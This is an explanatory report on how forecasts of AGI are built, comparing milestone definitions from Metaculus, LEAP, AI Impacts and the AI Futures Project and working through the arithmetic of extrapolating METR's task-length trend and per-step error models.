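# Forecasting AGI from the trend in multi-step reasoning: definitions, extrapolation and sufficient tests

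## What goes into a forecast of "AGI by a given year"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human breadth of ability. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could work on a contract, a chemistry problem or a holiday booking, much as an educated adult can. Forecasters' dates for AGI differ partly because they define the term in several incompatible ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the main forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on the supply of computing power, and the extrapolation of trends. To extrapolate, a forecaster finds a quantity that has risen steadily as AI has improved, extends the line, and reads off the year in which it crosses a level the forecaster takes to mean AGI.

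Much of the disagreement about dates comes from that choice of level, which people often leave out when they quote the result.

### The five parts

Suppose Ana forecasts at the end of 2026 that, by the end of 2028, one AI system will be able to do any job a person can do from a desk at home, and do it as well as an experienced employee. Her reasoning has five parts.

1. Milestone: one AI system can do any remote desk job as well as an experienced employee.
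2. Measure: the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that the best AI system completes half the time.
3. Trend: this length stands at 40 hours and doubles every four months.
4. Link: once the length reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, the system can do the jobs.
5. Deadline: 31 December 2028.

Anyone who quotes Ana's forecast will quote the milestone and the deadline, but leave out the measure, the trend and the link that the date depends on. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 50, which takes between five and six doublings, or a little under 23 months. That gives November 2028, about six weeks before Ana's deadline.

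Ben accepts Ana's measure and trend, but he thinks people do many desk jobs well only because of what they have picked up over several years. He therefore sets the link at 10,000 hours, about five working years. The factor is now 250, which takes eight doublings and gives a date of August 2029. Clara also accepts the trend, but she doubts that software tasks of any length provide much evidence about jobs that consist of teaching or negotiating, so she gets no date from it.

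Real forecasters disagree in the same way. Ana's measure is a simplified version of the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times in the data are close to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. These are objections to a link like Ana's, not to the trend.

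Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size, because the ratios depend on a rather indirect conversion of general test scores into hours. On Ana's trend, a factor of 33 corresponds to about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if so, adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

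The choice of measure can also change the date, even when the milestone stays the same. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, estimates when a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Extending the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027. Extending people's reports of how much AI speeds up their own work as an exponential gives mid-2028. The overall forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Ana would need the same condition, but she has not written it down.

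Her milestone also leaves open who decides that the system works as well as an experienced employee, on which jobs, and whether a system counts if it exists only inside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society, because these may be years apart. Forecasting platforms address such questions by writing resolution criteria, the rules for later judging a forecast true or false.

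### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text piece by piece. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it continues with "Paris". Developers usually add other software to the model before they sell it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. This distinction affects forecasts of what "one AI system" will do, because several specialised models behind one window might count as one system under some readings but not others.

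A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. The same report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", while a model with one checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose a coffee bean. Writing out the steps takes extra computing time for every answer, but it lets the model break a problem into smaller pieces, so forecasters are interested in how many steps a model can complete in a row before it makes a mistake.

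An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many turns to finish a task, as when a coding agent reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, sees a new failure and edits again. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents by their capabilities for perception, planning, memory and execution. Developers supply part of these capabilities through software outside the model, which gives it access to files, a browser or a record of its earlier work. An agent's score therefore measures the model and that software together.

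A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a well-known multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU became saturated within a few years. Sarma and colleagues report scores of about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 and over 86% for several models by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts.

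Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they saturate. A percentage cannot pass 100, and a benchmark may be useful for only months because its tasks cover a narrow band of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this by placing models from many benchmarks on one common scale. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on that scale, so extending the trend in a straight line from October 2025 adds about 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend and whether those drivers will last. Even with a common scale, nobody knows in advance what score would amount to AGI.

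Task length looks like a better candidate because hours have no upper limit, but the available test tasks limit how long a task length can be measured. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

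### Doubling times and the log scale

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For round numbers, suppose a task length starts at one hour and doubles every four months, as on Ana's trend.

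| Months from the start | Task length | Base-2 logarithm of the length (number of doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 9 |

The length grows by 7 hours in the first year and by 448 in the last, so on an ordinary chart the early points would lie near the bottom and the final one would be far above them. The base-2 logarithm of the length grows by 3 every year. A log scale spaces its marks by the logarithm, so 1, 8, 64 and 512 are equally far apart and the four points lie on a straight line.

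In symbols, if the length is $L_0$ at the start and the doubling time is $d$, then after a time $t$ it is $L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 L(t) = \log_2 L_0 + t/d$, which is the equation of a straight line with slope $1/d$. Turned round, the same equation gives the waiting time until the length reaches some target $L^*$:

$$t = d \cdot \log_2 (L^*/L_0)$$

This is the calculation that Ana and Ben did. Making the target ten times as long adds about 3.3 doubling times to the wait. With a doubling time of four months, that is 13 months, so two people whose targets differ tenfold get dates about a year apart. The doubling time matters more. If Ana keeps her target of 2,000 hours but uses a doubling time of seven months instead of four, her date moves from November 2028 to April 2030.

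Equal distances on the trend chart's log scale are equal multiples of human time, but not always equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart.

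### Medians, intervals and conditions

Ana gave a single date, but a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates. Suppose Ben puts 10% on the milestone arriving by the end of 2027, 50% on its arriving by August 2029 and 90% on its arriving by the end of 2040. August 2029 is his median, meaning he thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before that date as after it. The period from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040 is his 80% interval, since he puts 10% on either side of it. The interval is lopsided, with less than two years before the median and more than eleven after. Forecasts of this kind often have that shape because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now, while a stalled trend or a mistaken link can delay it by any amount.

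A median arrival date and a probability of arrival by a deadline are different forecasts, and news reports mix them up. Ben could put 35% on AGI by the end of 2028 while his median lies in 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If 35% and 65% are individual members' estimates, at least one member has a median before 2028 and at least one has a median in 2028 or later.

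A survey's median also summarizes different people's estimates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2060. These medians don't show how much the researchers' estimates varied.

The last two terms, necessary condition and sufficient condition, concern the link. A necessary condition must be met for the milestone to be reached. A sufficient condition is a result that, if observed, guarantees that the milestone has been reached. Some desk jobs include projects that run for a year, so the ability to complete very long tasks is plausibly necessary for Ana's milestone. Ana also treats it as sufficient, which is the only point Clara disputes. A condition can also be sufficient without being necessary. If one system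 had held every kind of remote job for a year, and employers could not tell its work from that of experienced staff, that would show that the milestone had been reached. Such a trial isn't necessary, though, because the system might have had the ability long before anyone arranged it.

Someone who accepts 2,000 hours as a necessary but not sufficient condition for AGI can still use Ana's arithmetic, but November 2028 is then only the earliest date on that trend. AGI could arrive that month or twenty years later.

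### Leading models in December 2026

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other leading recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the model behind both was tested before its release in November and solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring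 philosophical arguments.

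## Which milestones do forecasters mean by AGI?

Ana's milestone was one AI system that can do any desk job as well as an experienced employee. Other forecasters use "AGI" to mean that a system has passed a particular set of tests, or that an AI company would rather lose its researchers than its AI. The central dates that people quote for these milestones range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but the forecasters are also dating different events, so their dates would differ even if they agreed about the speed.

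### Passing a set of tests

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, hosts the two best-known questions of this kind. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Its conditions are ones that a typical college-educated person could meet without trouble. The system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a defunct contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people by chatting with them;
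- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

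The other question drops the word "weakly", and only some people could meet its conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces them in full. The system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people;
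- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which is the MMLU exam described earlier;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer, not the best of several.

In both questions, one unified system must meet all four conditions. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs "cobbled together" for the test. In the harder question, for instance, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question and report its progress while it builds the car.

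The rule has a large effect on the date. Suppose a forecaster expects some system to pass the exam in 2025, the programming test in 2026, the Turing test in 2028 and the assembly test in 2030. The forecast for "general AI" can't be earlier than 2030, and it will be later if the system that passes the assembly test can't also pass the Turing test. Faster progress on the exam wouldn't change the date. Leading models have scored high on MMLU for a long time, so the forecast probably depends little on the exam now and much more on the robotic assembly test.

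The harder question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can credibly state that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can vote that it does. A credible statement from the developers is therefore enough, even if nobody has seen a robot build a car. The question resolves as of the day the developers or others first publicly described the system, even if the ruling comes later.

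In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, with the middle half of the general AI distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. By late 2026 the median for the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had moved to 15 April 2030. Manifold's copy of the question, which uses the same text, has shown an expected year of 2036. The two sites have different forecasters, and Manifold's expected year is a mean, which a long tail of late dates pulls well past the median.

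### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by METR, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 1997 discussion of international security also defined AGI by the work it could do, as systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed.

OpenAI's definition is hard to use in forecasts. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and a system without a body might qualify by one measure and fail by another. The definition also lacks a cost limit and a designated judge. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition in their review for RAND, but under theirs a system would only have to match people at most economically valuable work.

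The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a definition with numbers in it. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

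- In "every primarily non-physical occupation", it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The 90th percentile means better than about nine in ten of the people who do the job. The human standard stays at its 2025 level, so employees who improve by using AI do not raise it. The cost limit is generous. If a tax adviser costs $60 an hour, the AI may cost $300 for the same work. The system is allowed to be bad at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it must meet the standard in every occupation, which is the demanding part. It could outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers and still fail because of one other occupation.

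LEAP's panel members forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a qualifying system goes on sale. A footnote to the same publication instead defines the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a higher human standard, has no explicit cost limit and doesn't require the system to cover every occupation. The difference could matter when comparing LEAP's dates with others.

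In a poll that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both years are conditional on the panel reaching its majority before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80% in both groups. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that condition, someone who held all of the experts' median answers would put 40% (0.8 × 0.5) on AGI by 2050 and 60% on AGI by 2065. For that person, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, seven or eight years later than the 2050 that news reports quote as the experts' median.

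AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones that don't involve percentiles. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from autumn 2023. The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, which means that someone could build machines to do the job "better and more cheaply than human workers".

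Both milestones include physical work, and both require machines to be cheaper than people, whereas under LEAP they can be five times as expensive. But neither milestone requires anyone to build or sell the machines. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The survey questions have no resolution criteria, so no one will rule on whether the forecasts were right.

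The researchers' combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For full automation of labour, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, not the median respondent's answer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title includes the words "sooner than we thought", presents a newer survey from 2024, so the 2023 dates are probably later than those AI researchers would give now.

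### Replacing the staff of an AI company

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over the work of building AI, because its members expect AI to take over other kinds of work soon afterwards. It uses three milestones, and its members call only the last one AGI.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say an AI company has an Automated Coder when, if it had to give up either its human programmers or its coding AI, it would choose to lose the programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, defines the milestone by what the leading AI company would choose.

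The Automated Coder milestone is easier to reach than it sounds, because an AI can meet it while human engineers are still extremely useful. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a month with AI and 30 without it, and the AI alone would produce 40. If forced to choose between the engineers and the AI, the company would keep the AI, because 40 is more than 30. But firing the engineers would reduce output by 60 units a month, so no sensible company would do it voluntarily.

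The Superhuman AI Researcher, described earlier, involves the same kind of choice, but the automated researchers are compared with the world's best human researchers working without AI rather than with the company's own staff.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo and colleagues use this definition to chart how their AGI forecasts have changed. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. They write "better than" top experts where the April text has "at least as good as", which is unlikely to move a forecast date by much.

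All the forecasters in the update expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The 35–65% chance before 2028 mentioned earlier is for TED-AI. Someone who reports that the AI Futures Project expects AGI in 2027 has probably confused the two milestones.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the newest date for each milestone. "Central date" means the year or month in which a forecast reaches 50% probability, except in the last two rows, where the forecasters published their views in another form.

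| Milestone | Criterion | Physical tasks? | Cost condition | Who judges | Central date | Date of poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | One system meets four conditions, including SAT mathematics and an Atari game | No | None | Metaculus, under the question's rules | September 2027 | July 2026 |
| General AI, Metaculus | One system meets four harder conditions | Yes, building a model car | None | Developers, or a committee of three | April 2030 | Late 2026 |
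| AGI, LEAP panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | Beats the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of tasks | No | At most five times human labour | A majority of the panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better | Yes | Cheaper than people | Nobody | 2047 | Autumn 2023 |
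| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better | Yes | Cheaper than people | Nobody | 2116 | Autumn 2023 |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None | Nobody named | None | None |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Company would give up its engineers before its coding AI | No | Implicit in the company's choice | Nobody | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
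| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues | Company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | No | Implicit in the company's choice | Nobody | "Likely" in 2027 | November 2026 |
| TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues | Matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None | Nobody | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The April dates for the Automated Coder are out of date, since the same forecasters now expect the harder Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

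### How much of the spread comes from the definition?

To answer this, it is better to compare two milestones that the same group forecast at the same time than to compare rows of the table, because both the milestone and the forecasters change from row to row.

The AI Impacts surveys come close to comparing the same people's forecasts for both milestones. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation, so no one answered both questions, but both groups came from one pool of researchers. In 2023 there were 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The resulting dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

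The researchers' answers place full automation about 70 years after HLMI, but the difference between the definitions does not justify that gap. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do, since an occupation consists of tasks. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a particular surgeon may make full automation seem further away than the phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may also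 have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have dated the adoption of the machines despite instructions not to. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their summary of the survey, where they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Question wording also affected answers in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) with the first wording and 34 years away (2057) with the second. The milestone was the same, and the difference came entirely from how respondents had to express their answers. So when two surveys have medians ten or fifteen years apart, their respondents may not disagree.

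AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations rather than choosing between them, and recommends quoting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting this range is more honest than quoting either median, but averaging two contradictory answers does not show which was closer to what the researchers believe.

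The two Metaculus questions make a better comparison because their conditions differ in difficulty and their dates fall in the expected order. In July 2026 the medians were three years and two months apart. Most of that gap presumably comes from the robot requirement and the tougher Turing test. But the gap has changed even though the wording of the questions hasn't. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's question showed October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a gap of five years and eight months. Over the next nine months, forecasters moved the easier milestone by six weeks and the harder one by more than two and a half years.

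Within the AI Futures Project, the choice of milestone matters even less. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year, because they expect automated researchers to speed up AI progress so much that the remaining cognitive work does not take long. The differences between members were larger. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition, model and data, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about dates.

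These comparisons within groups suggest that a real difference in difficulty shifts forecasts by between a few months and six years. The AI Futures Project's forecast is more than a decade earlier than the LEAP experts', and the difficulty of the milestones can't explain that gap. An AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would outperform the 90th percentile at most tasks in most desk jobs, so TED-AI is at least about as hard as LEAP's AGI. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

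LEAP's other conditions could explain part of this gap. The system has to be on sale, within the cost limit, and recognised by a majority of the panel. The LEAP forecasts also allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures forecasts exclude. But these conditions would explain the whole gap only if a company kept its TED-AI off the market for many years or ran it at an enormous cost. The November update also came half a year after the LEAP poll. It used a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panel had not seen that estimate, and some LEAP members might give earlier dates today.

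The LEAP poll also includes a question that leaves little room for differing definitions. The panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. When the poll began, the longest tasks on which a model had reached that success rate took experts 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In the same month, Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. If the task length at 80% success grows at that rate, it will reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027. The dates therefore differ by about three years even though the milestone is the same. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

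Not every disagreement is about pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with early and late AGI dates had predicted that year's benchmark scores about equally well. Some of them expected the same scores but drew different conclusions from them, as Ana and Clara do. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for HLMI in that survey was 2030, against 2047 among AI researchers in 2023. But the later survey's HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, and people who choose to fill in a survey about AI forecasting are not a random sample of AI researchers, so the two medians don't show how much of the 17-year gap comes from leaving out physical work.

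Forecasters also disagree about the order in which jobs will be automated. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The AI Futures Project expects coding to be automated first and to help automate the rest. Someone who expects programming to be among the last jobs automated would forecast nearly the same date for an Automated Coder as for AGI.

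The choice of definition therefore matters more if the forecaster expects slower progress. If one milestone requires tasks ten times as long as another does, the two are only 13 months apart at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, as they are on Ana's trend. The median LEAP expert's answer about eight-hour tasks implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, which puts them five to six and a half years apart.

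## What does it mean for a model to reason over more steps?

Ana measures AI progress in hours of human work. Other people describe the same progress by saying that models can reason over more steps, and they may mean any of four things:

- the step count, which is the number of dependent operations a model must get right in sequence to solve a problem;
- the number of tokens in the model's chain of thought, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one;
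- the difficulty of the problem, in the sense of how hard it is to work out what to do;
- the time that a human expert needs for the task.

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to how hard it is or how long it takes a person. *LEAD* (2026) uses two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, to study how models fail on long tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of $n$ pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks and Checkers Jumping with 31 pieces in each block both take 1,023 moves, but they need not be equally hard. A child who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi could make 1,023 moves in a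 little over half an hour, at two seconds each, while a mathematician might need a month to find a proof with twenty steps.

The amount of text a model writes isn't proportional to the step count either. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. When the chain grew from 24 steps to 48, the text per step rose from 144 tokens to 195, so twice the steps took 2.7 times the text. On independent sums, the text per step fell slightly. On puzzles far too large for a model, even the total can fall. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the model in effect abandons such puzzles early.

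Human time, the quantity on Ana's chart, measures how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR also doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

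### From accuracy per step to length of task

The simplest model of a long task has three assumptions. The AI gets each step right with the same probability $p$, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the result. A chain of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. To find the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

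For any other success rate $s$, replace 0.5 with $s$.

| Accuracy per step | Error rate | 50% length (steps) | 80% length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 1 in 200 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, roughly doubles the 50% length. When $p$ is near 1, $\ln p$ is very close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

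*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. To increase its 50% length from 512 steps to 1,024, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 99.865% to 99.932%. The change would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it would appear as a doubling on a chart like Ana's. The length can keep doubling at a steady pace even if accuracy per step improves by less each time.

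Agents that can test their work can fix some of their mistakes, so it is too strict to assume that one error ruins the whole task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, then finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, even though the agent gets steps right the first time no more often than before. A trend in task length can therefore come from better checking as well as from better reasoning.

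### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, but the same idea works with minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

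If the hazard is constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time determines the length for every other success rate. The 80% length is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% length, and the 99% length is about a seventieth of it. With a constant hazard, Ana's 40-hour system would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks and 99% of the time on 35-minute tasks. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with lengths of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to 0.322 to fit a constant hazard, given the noise in the data.

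Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, fits Ord's model much worse. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives its original 50% estimate as 289 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% length of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's 80% figure as 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is therefore 0.09, compared with a predicted 0.32. This ratio is imprecise because METR's 95% interval for the 50% length runs from under two hours to over twenty hours, but even the bottom of that interval would give a ratio of only 0.25.

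A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a gap this large, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. On two-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 6% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. On 21-minute tasks, it succeeds at 62% and 99%, or 80% overall. The 80% length is therefore 0.18 times the 50% length, even though each task follows Ord's model. A wider spread of difficulty makes the ratio even smaller.

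METR's data contain such a mixture. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Opus 4.5 also did better on some longer tasks than on shorter ones. According to a commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen. So a five-hour horizon describes an average over tasks that the model mostly can or mostly can't do. It doesn't mean that the model will reliably make five hours of steady progress before something goes wrong.

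Error recovery is another possible explanation, but only if it improves during the task. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten at every stage can complete longer tasks at both 50% and 80% reliability, but the ratio between the two lengths stays at 0.322. The ratio shrinks if the hazard falls as the task goes on, for example because most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start.

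Gus Hamilton tested for a falling hazard with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found a $k$ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard. If the result is right, people would succeed more often than an AI with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and less often on very short ones.

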